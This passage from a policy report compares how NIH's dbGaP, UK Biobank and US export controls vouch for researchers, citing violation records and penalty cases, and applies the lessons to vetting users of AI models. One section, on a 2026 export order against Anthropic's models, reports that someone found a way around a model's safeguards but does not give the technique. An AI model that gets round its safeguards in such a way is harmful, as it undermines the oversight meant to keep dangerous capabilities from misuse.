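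NIH's rules mainly protect the volunteers' privacy, so they are little help in spotting someone who wants to build a weapon. They are more useful as a model for how a scientist, a university and an outside body can share responsibility for vouching. NIH has also published a list of what went wrong.

### A professor asks, the university signs, NIH decides

dbGaP's rules regulate what people do with files, so unlike the biosafety and select agent rules, they could cover the doctoral student who designs vaccine proteins on a computer. Suppose she wants to know whether people with certain genes would respond better to her vaccine.

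She can't request the data herself. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* limits applications to permanent employees at the level of a professor or senior researcher who directly oversee staff and trainees. Graduate students and postdocs can only work on a project that such a person leads. Her PI would write a description of the research and submit the request, which the system would send to the university's signing official to review and co-sign.

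An NIH data access committee decides on each request. According to NCBI, the part of NIH that runs dbGaP, the committee checks that the proposed research fits the limits on each dataset, such as a rule that only cancer researchers may use it. It can also question a project whose purpose is unclear or that might stigmatize a group. Approval lasts one year.

NIH also stops one person from filling several roles. Common reasons for rejection include the PI listing himself as the signing official or IT director, and the signing official having a personal Gmail address. These simple checks prevent a professor from approving his own request.

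The university vouches for the scientist, and NIH judges the proposed use of the data. The university therefore has less power than OpenAI's customers, who choose their own users. But a researcher who lied convincingly about the project would probably win approval, as they would from a biosafety committee.

### What the signing official signs

Under NIH's Data Use Certification, the agreement that comes with the data, the university certifies that the PI is in good standing, with no known sanctions, and that the description of the research is truthful. The signing official also assures NIH that the project follows the law and the university's policies, and that other relevant departments, such as IT, agree with NIH's principles.

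The signing official can easily check the PI's standing but would have trouble checking the description of the research. The official usually works in the grants office and may never have met the PI, let alone the student.

The signing official now has a more concrete requirement to check, which is the security of the computers that hold the data. Since 25 January 2025, universities have had to meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive government information on non-government computers. *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests*, an internal form at the University of California, San Diego, warns researchers that the signing office can't approve a request until their computers comply. Virginia Tech's *Accessing NIH Controlled-Access Datasets* restricts the data to two approved computing systems and bans personal laptops.

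WashU's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* requires each department at Washington University in St. Louis to pay for its own compliant facility, with an internal review every year and an outside review every three years. A small college may decide that one geneticist's project isn't worth the cost.

NIH is more lenient than the security standard suggests. COGR's *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) reports that the agency refused universities' request for more time but let them deviate from some of the controls. ABCD Study's *NIST Attestation Language* (2026), which covers data from a large study of adolescent brain development, counts an institution as compliant if it has a plan to fix its security gaps. The PI attests to compliance, although few biologists could tell whether a university's servers meet a federal security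 standard.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, NIH extended much the same system to its other repositories of restricted data. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) scheduled most of the access rules to take effect in November 2025 and most of the security rules in February 2026. The signing official must attest that each applicant works at the institution and is senior enough to apply. Both the official and the applicant must verify their identities again every year.

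Repositories must also record who logs in and what they download, and federal rules require agencies to keep such records for 30 months. The records are meant to help NIH investigate incidents. The guidebook doesn't require anyone to search them for suspicious downloads before an incident.

The standard terms contain no indemnity. Each party bears its own losses, and NIH's liability is limited to what federal law allows. A state university that couldn't legally accept OpenAI's indemnity clause could therefore sign NIH's agreement without an exception. NIH relies instead on its power to cut off access and seek a court order.

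More changes may follow. NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) collects comments that NIH received between December 2025 and March 2026 on a draft policy for controlled-access data.

### Who needs a request of their own

NIH doesn't approve every person individually. Coverage depends on seniority and employer.

| Person | How NIH's rules cover them |
|---|---|
| The PI | Applies, with the signing official's co-signature |
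| A student, postdoc or technician in the PI's group | Becomes an approved user by working on the project under supervision |
| A professor elsewhere in the same university | The PI lists them on the request |
| A professor at another university | Submits a separate request, which their own signing official must approve |

The last row would apply to the student's collaborator. If he runs his own laboratory, he would apply through his own university, using the same project title and description as the student's PI. If he is a postdoc, his supervisor would have to apply. The 2025 guidebook also allows a single request signed by both scientists and both signing officials.

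Once NIH has approved both groups, they can send each other the data securely without asking permission for each file, which is sensible for people who work together every day. The arrangement also means each scientist has an employer who has agreed to be responsible for them. In the AI plans where a PI simply adds members, a collaborator's employer may not know they have access.

Because collaborators must apply separately, one whose university hasn't made its computers compliant can't have the data, however trustworthy he is. Some scientists will be tempted to email him a file instead, which nobody at NIH would see.

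The arrangement for students is much looser. The student would become an approved user because she works for the PI, and NIH might never assess her individually. If she worked only from a copy on the laboratory's server, her name might not appear in NIH's download records either. This arrangement saves a lot of paperwork in a group that takes on new students every year, and the PI knows who they are. But if a file leaked from that server, NIH would have to ask the university who had access to it.

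NIH's rules on departures have the same gap. A PI who changes jobs has to close the project before leaving and submit a new request through the new university. If the PI forgets to close the project, the 2025 terms require the old university to tell NIH immediately. They don't require this when a student leaves with a copy of the data on her laptop.

The select agent programme, at the other extreme, clears each person separately. A developer could combine the two approaches more easily than NIH can, because every user of a hosted model already needs an account. The PI would still apply and supervise, but each student would have a named login.

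### What went wrong, and who paid for it

NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* reports 38 violations and 42,292 approved requests up to July 2018, or about one violation per 1,100 approved requests. NIH's case-by-case list, *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018), is more informative than the rate.

NIH itself made many of the mistakes. Of the 24 cases that it filed under research or data access, 11 began with its software, its file settings or its committees. In two of those 11, a committee approved a request by accident. In a separate security case, a software bug recorded a rejection as an approval, and the scientist downloaded the data. An AI developer that runs its own approval system should expect similar errors.

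Scientists caused the other 13. In seven cases they used the data for research they hadn't described, which a signing official would have trouble noticing. One scientist posted restricted information on a public website. Another gave data to a journal's editors, who had asked for it during peer review. None of the 38 summaries describes anyone trying to hurt a volunteer.

NIH suspended scientists for one to six months in 14 of the 38 cases, but it didn't suspend an institution in any of the 38. In one case it recommended that the signing official get training in overseeing projects, and the university promised that the official would review every research description in future. The official's signature had apparently been close to a formality at that university, but a single case doesn't show how common this is.

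The penalties don't match the seriousness of the breach very well. One scientist put data on a file-sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded it. The scientist reported the mistake within 24 hours and lost access for six months. Scientists who published results before an agreed date also lost access for six months, although NIH says early publication doesn't affect the protection of volunteers. The first case might have discouraged other scientists from reporting their own mistakes.

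NIH seems to have become more lenient since. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025) found 40 further violations across NIH's genomic repositories between July 2018 and May 2024. As of September 2024, NIH had imposed penalties for eight of them and was still investigating nine. It often didn't punish researchers who reported themselves and fixed the problem quickly.

| Violation, July 2018 to May 2024 | Cases |
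|---|---|
| Publication didn't cite the NIH database | 10 |
| Research outside the approved request | 7 |
| Security breach, such as a compromised server | 7 |
| Research that broke the limits on a dataset | 3 |
| Unapproved people used the data | 3 |
| Data still contained identifying details | 3 |
| Other | 7 |

GAO doesn't treat the ten missing citations as security or data-management violations, so the more serious total is 30 in almost six years.

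### Few violations, or few that anyone noticed

Thirty is a suspiciously small number. In the 2023 fiscal year alone, NIH approved nearly 37,000 of about 47,200 requests for restricted data. The much smaller select agent programme received 273 reports of releases in a single year. The comparison is rough, because a laboratory accident is easier to notice than a misused file and one project can involve many data requests. Still, greater care among geneticists probably doesn't explain so large a difference.

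More likely, NIH misses violations because it rarely looks for them. GAO found that NIH learned of them from annual reports, researchers who came forward, and whistleblowers. NIH didn't check in advance that universities were encrypting the data and locking their server rooms as promised, and investigated only when it had reason to suspect a problem.

NIH officials told GAO that the volume of research would make comprehensive checks difficult. GAO replied that NIH could make better use of the renewal requests and progress reports it already reads, and recommended proactive monitoring. NIH agreed. The 2025 and 2026 rules make some progress by requiring an independent review of repositories' security, but universities that download the data still mostly vouch for themselves.

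One NIH programme, All of Us, already does better. It aims to collect health and genetic data from at least a million Americans, and it makes researchers analyse the data on its own cloud platform. GAO reports that the programme audits researchers at random and gets automatic alerts when someone moves a large amount of data. It can do this because the data stay on its platform, and a company that hosts an AI model on its own servers can monitor users for the same reason.

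### The UK Biobank data on sale

In April 2026, health records from 500,000 British volunteers appeared for sale on a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. The records came from UK Biobank, a charity that supplies medical data to researchers around the world. Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach* (2026) reports three listings. Three research institutions in China had downloaded the data legitimately, according to a British minister quoted in The News' *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China*, and nobody had hacked UK Biobank to get it.

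UK Biobank found the listings itself. It told volunteers in *A message to our participants* that Alibaba had swiftly removed the listings and that the charity had been advised there were no sales. The data contained no names or addresses, but Pharmaceutical Technology's *500,000 patients’ data for sale online after UK Biobank breach* reports that the data could include sex, age, and month and year of birth. The charity didn't identify the institutions or explain who had posted the listings.

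UK Biobank suspended the three institutions as well as the individuals involved, and Nature's *Open data is key to genomics research* (2026) later described bans on the institutions. This is tougher than anything in NIH's list of cases, and shows that a data provider will sometimes punish a whole institution. UK Biobank also paused access for every other researcher, including those who had followed the rules, while its board investigated, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026).

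The institutions had all signed contracts, and each had presumably looked like a reasonable partner. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) concludes that vetting institutions and researchers "is not enough". That seems right, although the case doesn't show that vetting is useless, because nobody knows how many dishonest applicants it kept out.

The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* reports that an investigation in March had already found dozens of leaks of UK Biobank data through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A researcher could easily upload a data file along with an analysis by mistake. A provider therefore has to watch for carelessness as well as theft, and an institution's good reputation does little to prevent carelessness.

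### A copy stays where it is

Suspending the three institutions stopped them from getting more data, but it couldn't remove the copies they already had. NIH has the same problem with honest users. In one case, an investigator submitted data from 77 people who hadn't agreed to broad sharing, and 64 approved users downloaded the file before NIH removed it. NIH had to ask all 64 to destroy their copies and any resulting analyses. It recorded that they had done so, but it couldn't search every hard drive to confirm it.

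Access to a hosted model is much easier to withdraw than access to downloaded data. If OpenAI closes the student's account, she can't ask another question, and she has no copy of the model to destroy. The developer can also see what she asked last month, whereas NIH can see that a laboratory downloaded a dataset but not what anyone did with it afterwards. A developer can therefore reasonably approve people somewhat more readily than a data provider that allows downloads, as long as it monitors how they use the model.

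But the developer cannot take back the answers she has already saved. After the sale listings, UK Biobank strictly limited the size of files that researchers can take off its platform. That makes it harder to copy the records of half a million people, but a similar limit on an AI model's output would do little, because the sequence of a dangerous protein can fit in a short email.

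## Export controls: who was penalized when a university's access control failed

Emailing a protein design can be an export, and under American law the design may count as exported even if it never leaves the country. If the doctoral student's supervisor shows certain controlled information to a foreign colleague in the next office, the law treats this as sending it to the colleague's home country. Universities therefore already limit some people's access to technology by nationality. In three well-documented cases where universities' export controls failed, one professor went to prison, but no university had to pay a fine up front.

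### When a conversation counts as an export

The State Department controls military technology, and the Commerce Department controls civilian goods and technology that could have military or weapons uses, including some pathogens and toxins and the know-how to produce them. Under both sets of rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is an export, which Commerce calls a deemed export. Even a conversation or a look at a machine can count as an export if it reveals the technology.

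Under Commerce's rules, whether the university needs a licence to share technology with someone depends on the technology and on the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign. The university may therefore need a licence to share a file with one student but not with another, and it may no longer need one for the first student once she gets a green card.

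Most university science avoids these controls through an exemption for fundamental research. The exemption covers research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as long as they haven't accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A sponsor can usually review a paper before publication to protect its trade secrets, but a right to block the paper would normally end the exemption. Published information is generally exempt too, so a foreign student can read a virology textbook.

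The exemption protects research results more than the information and materials used to produce them. If a company shares a secret manufacturing method with a lab, a foreign student may need a licence to see it, even if the lab will publish all its results. Equipment and biological samples aren't exempt either.

The doctoral student plans to publish her vaccine designs, so they would probably qualify for the exemption. The answers she gets from a less-restricted AI model are harder to classify because they are an input to her research. If an answer contained unpublished know-how about producing a controlled pathogen, the exemption might not cover it.

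### Screening and technology control plans

A university's export office spends much of its time on screening, which means comparing the names of visitors, collaborators and recipients of shipments with government lists of restricted people and organizations. Software does this quickly, but it checks only the names that someone enters. The office also reads research contracts for clauses that would end the exemption. When the university sponsors a foreign employee for an H-1B work visa, it must certify whether the job requires a deemed-export licence. Student visas don't require that certification, so the university might never check whether a doctoral student's work requires a licence.

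If a project involves controlled technology, the office usually writes a technology control plan with the PI. A typical plan identifies the technology, the people who may use it and their citizenship, and the rooms and computers that will hold it. Everyone listed signs the plan. It might require a locked room, an encrypted drive and separate meetings for the controlled part of the project.

These plans are closer to what an AI developer would want than a biosafety approval is, because they name people and cover information. But the PI runs the lab where the plan applies, and the export office is usually in another building.

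### The professor who ignored the export office

John Reece Roth was an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee. He was also a part-owner of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, which the US Air Force had hired to develop plasma devices for controlling military drones, and he consulted on the project. Judge Martin described the case in *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011), when a federal appeals court upheld Roth's conviction.

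Roth had signed a subcontract that acknowledged the work was export-controlled and barred foreign nationals from the project. He still proposed two graduate assistants, one American and one Chinese. After the company objected, the American student handled the controlled data at the company while the Chinese student worked at the university without it.

This was a simple version of a technology control plan, and it failed. The Chinese student eventually got the company's weekly reports. He also worked with a test device built for the drone project, and an Iranian student had access to the device several times.

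The university's export officer became involved only when Roth wanted the Iranian student to replace the Chinese student, who was finishing his doctorate. The company objected again, so Roth sought support from a university administrator who handled research contracts, and she sent him to the export officer. Roth told the officer that the subject was already public. The officer concluded that the data were controlled and told him so, and the Chinese student came off the project. She also warned Roth not to take anything from the current phase on his upcoming trip to China.

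Roth traveled to China in May 2006 with a paper report, a flash drive holding more reports, and a laptop containing a related weapons proposal. Nobody opened the electronic files there, but Roth had the Chinese student send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address. In the autumn of 2007, he gave the Iranian student access to it.

A jury convicted Roth in 2008 of conspiracy, 15 illegal exports and wire fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*, the judge sentenced Roth, then 72, to 48 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He began the sentence in 2012, after his appeals failed, and left prison in February 2015, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*. The same source describes his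 conviction as the first for a deemed export.

The indictment named Roth and the company, but not the university or either student. The university was legally a victim, because the wire fraud conviction was for defrauding it of Roth's honest services. The FBI publicly thanked the university for helping with the investigation.

The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were on the government's list of military technology. The court cited the university export officer's warnings when it explained why a jury could conclude that he knew he was breaking the law.

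The warnings were good evidence against Roth, but they didn't keep the data out of China. The officer was right but had no practical way to check what was in his luggage. She also first heard about the project from the person who most wanted her to approve it.

### Equipment for Pakistan and fruit flies in the post

The other two universities broke Commerce's rules by shipping items abroad, so neither case involves a foreign student's access. Both cases are still useful because the government charged the institution.

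In 2007, the University of Massachusetts Lowell sent an atmospheric testing device, antennae and cables worth $204,350 to Pakistan's space agency without the export licence it needed. The goods weren't on the US Commerce Department's list of controlled technology, but the university needed a licence because the space agency had been on the department's Entity List of restricted organizations since 1998 for nuclear or missile activities.

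The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces these rules, ended the case in 2013 with its *Order Relating to University of Massachusetts at Lowell*. The order set a $100,000 penalty but suspended all of it for two years, after which the bureau would waive it if the university committed no further violations. The university neither admitted nor denied the charges, and the order doesn't charge any individual. The maximum fine was $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the goods, whichever was greater, for a total of $633,740 for the two shipments.

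Commerce's papers don't describe what the university had done to prevent the violation. In *Cloudy, with a Chance of Fines*, a talk to research universities, Burns (2013) thought the university had probably had a compliance programme and reported itself, but noted that Commerce no longer disclosed whether a violator had come forward. Burns also pointed to a joint publication about the atmosphere over Karachi and Islamabad, and asked whether this was fundamental research. It may have been, but the exemption for fundamental research wouldn't have covered equipment.

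A name search would probably have caught the problem, since the agency had been listed for almost nine years. The export office at the University of Louisville (2013) used the case to explain to its researchers why screening matters.

Indiana University's Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center, which supplies fruit flies to other laboratories, sent out flies carrying a gene for part of the toxin ricin. Commerce controls that part of the toxin, and the centre made 42 shipments between 2017 and 2021 without a licence. The case was less alarming than it sounds. That part of the toxin isn't dangerous by itself, and scientists often use such flies to study development. Export Compliance Daily's *US University Dodges Fine After Disclosing Export Violations to BIS* (2024) reports that the shipments went to 30 institutions in 16 destinations, none of them on a government list of concern, and were worth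 about $580 in total.

The university's own export office found the shipments and reported them, according to the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney. The university cooperated and admitted the violations. In *BIS Settles Alleged Export Control Violations with Indiana University* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security credits this for its decision not to impose a fine. The maximum fine for the 42 violations, at $364,992 each, would have been $15.3 million.

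Instead, the university had to train its administrators and give two talks about its mistakes, one to directors of other stock centres and one to other universities' export staff. Commerce also imposed a one-year ban on exporting certain biological materials, but suspended it, so the centre could keep shipping as long as the university followed the rules.

### Who carried the penalty

| | Tennessee | UMass Lowell | Indiana |
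|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | A professor gave foreign students military data and took data to China | The university shipped equipment to a listed Pakistani agency | The university posted flies carrying part of a toxin gene |
| Who faced charges | The professor and a company | The university | The university |
| What the university had done | Warned the professor, after a student already had access | Commerce's order doesn't say | Found the shipments and reported them |
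| Penalty for an individual | Four-year prison sentence | None in the order | None in the settlement |
| Penalty for the university | None | $100,000, suspended | Training, two talks and a suspended export ban |

In these cases, the individual was punished for knowingly breaking the law, while the university was held responsible for failing to get licences and received much lighter penalties. A suspended penalty still means lawyers' fees, staff time and some embarrassment, but it would barely affect a large university's budget.

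Three cases are too few to show how the government usually behaves. Roth, a professor, had been warned, and he was criminally prosecuted over military data, while the other two were civil cases about shipments. Any of those differences could explain why he went to prison and nobody at Lowell or Indiana did. The records also don't show whether either university disciplined anyone privately.

Published penalties are an unusual sample too, because they leave out cases that were resolved privately. In August 2024, Commerce reviewed universities' disclosures of their own violations. Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024) reports that some universities had responded with stricter training, new offices and better tracking. Roth isn't the only individual to face consequences. A Bureau of Industry and Security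 (2025) briefing for universities describes another case, in which three people had pleaded guilty and a university employee had lost their job. Working out how often universities are penalized would require a full list of cases, including those that ended with a private warning.

The cases show that sponsorship does not always move accountability to the institution. Tennessee employed Roth and housed one of the laboratories, but it was not penalized. Sponsors can be fined heavily, as Texas A&M was when it paid $1 million over select agents, but the professor who gave people access can also take all the blame.

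Roth's case gives universities a strong reason to put warnings in writing. A written warning helps much more if it leads somebody to check the access list than if the university just files the email. Indiana had a better reason to act, because finding and reporting its own mistake very likely saved it money. An AI developer could copy the suspended penalty. If a university honestly reported a shared login, the developer could put it on probation for a year instead of closing 500 accounts, and close them if it happened again.

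### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

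Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The government was worried about hacking, not biology. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found it. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

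An earlier federal rule was meant to control advanced models' weights, but the government announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The June order went further in one respect by restricting people who only used a model on the company's servers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

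On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The letter lifting them specifically mentions deemed exports (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on future releases. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

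### If a university had to vouch for nationality

A university that sponsored AI users under a similar order would first need to know who counted as a foreign national. Commerce's usual rules don't treat green-card holders as foreign, but Anthropic didn't mention any exception in its public statement. At a university with hundreds of international staff, many of them permanent residents, the definition would determine whether a large share of the accounts were allowed.

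It would then have to match its AI accounts with citizenship records, which sit in several offices and may not cover an outside collaborator.

Suppose 150 of a university's 500 users are foreign nationals and must lose access. If the university has already matched accounts to citizenship records, it can close those 150 immediately. If it hasn't, it has to close all 500, as Anthropic did on a much larger scale, and the other 350 people lose access only because nobody can tell which users are foreign nationals. This is one of the better practical arguments for delegated vetting, since a university can check citizenship far more easily than a software company can. The developer would need only a yes or no for each account, not passport copies.

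Closing the accounts might not cut off all access. Greenberg Traurig warned companies to look for indirect access, such as an internal tool that passes employees' questions to the restricted model. A lab with its own chatbot would have to check for this too. The university would also need to know whether an American student could read the model's answer aloud at a group meeting. An order that restricts only the use of the model might allow it, but if the answer contained controlled technology, reading it to foreign members of the group could be a deemed export.

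In a virology lab where half the members are from abroad, the PI would have to divide the work by citizenship, much as Roth's project did. That arrangement failed with two assistants, and it would be harder to maintain in a group of 20 who share files all day.

The best argument for using nationality is that foreign governments look for sensitive technology in universities and may pressure a student whose family still lives under their control. Citizenship is also easier to verify than intent. But it is almost no help in judging whether a particular student is honest. In Roth's case, the students' nationality made their access illegal, but Roth, the professor in charge, deceived the university, and he is the person a sponsor would have asked to vouch for them.

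A ban on all foreign nationals is also far broader than the select agent rules, which bar most nationals of a few listed countries and require individual checks for everyone else. A biology programme that excluded every international student would lose many of the people who do the work, and the ban wouldn't stop an American with bad intentions. Universities shouldn't adopt such a ban voluntarily as a precaution, because American law also restricts discrimination by citizenship and national origin.

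If an order required licences and the doctoral student were from abroad, the university could apply for one, but she would have to use a weaker model in the meantime, possibly for months. If a clerk wrongly recorded her as a permanent resident, her access might be an unlicensed export even though everyone had acted in good faith. Indiana's experience suggests that Commerce would be lenient with a university that found and reported the error. But Indiana was shipping harmless flies, and officials worried enough to shut down a model on a Friday evening might be less lenient.
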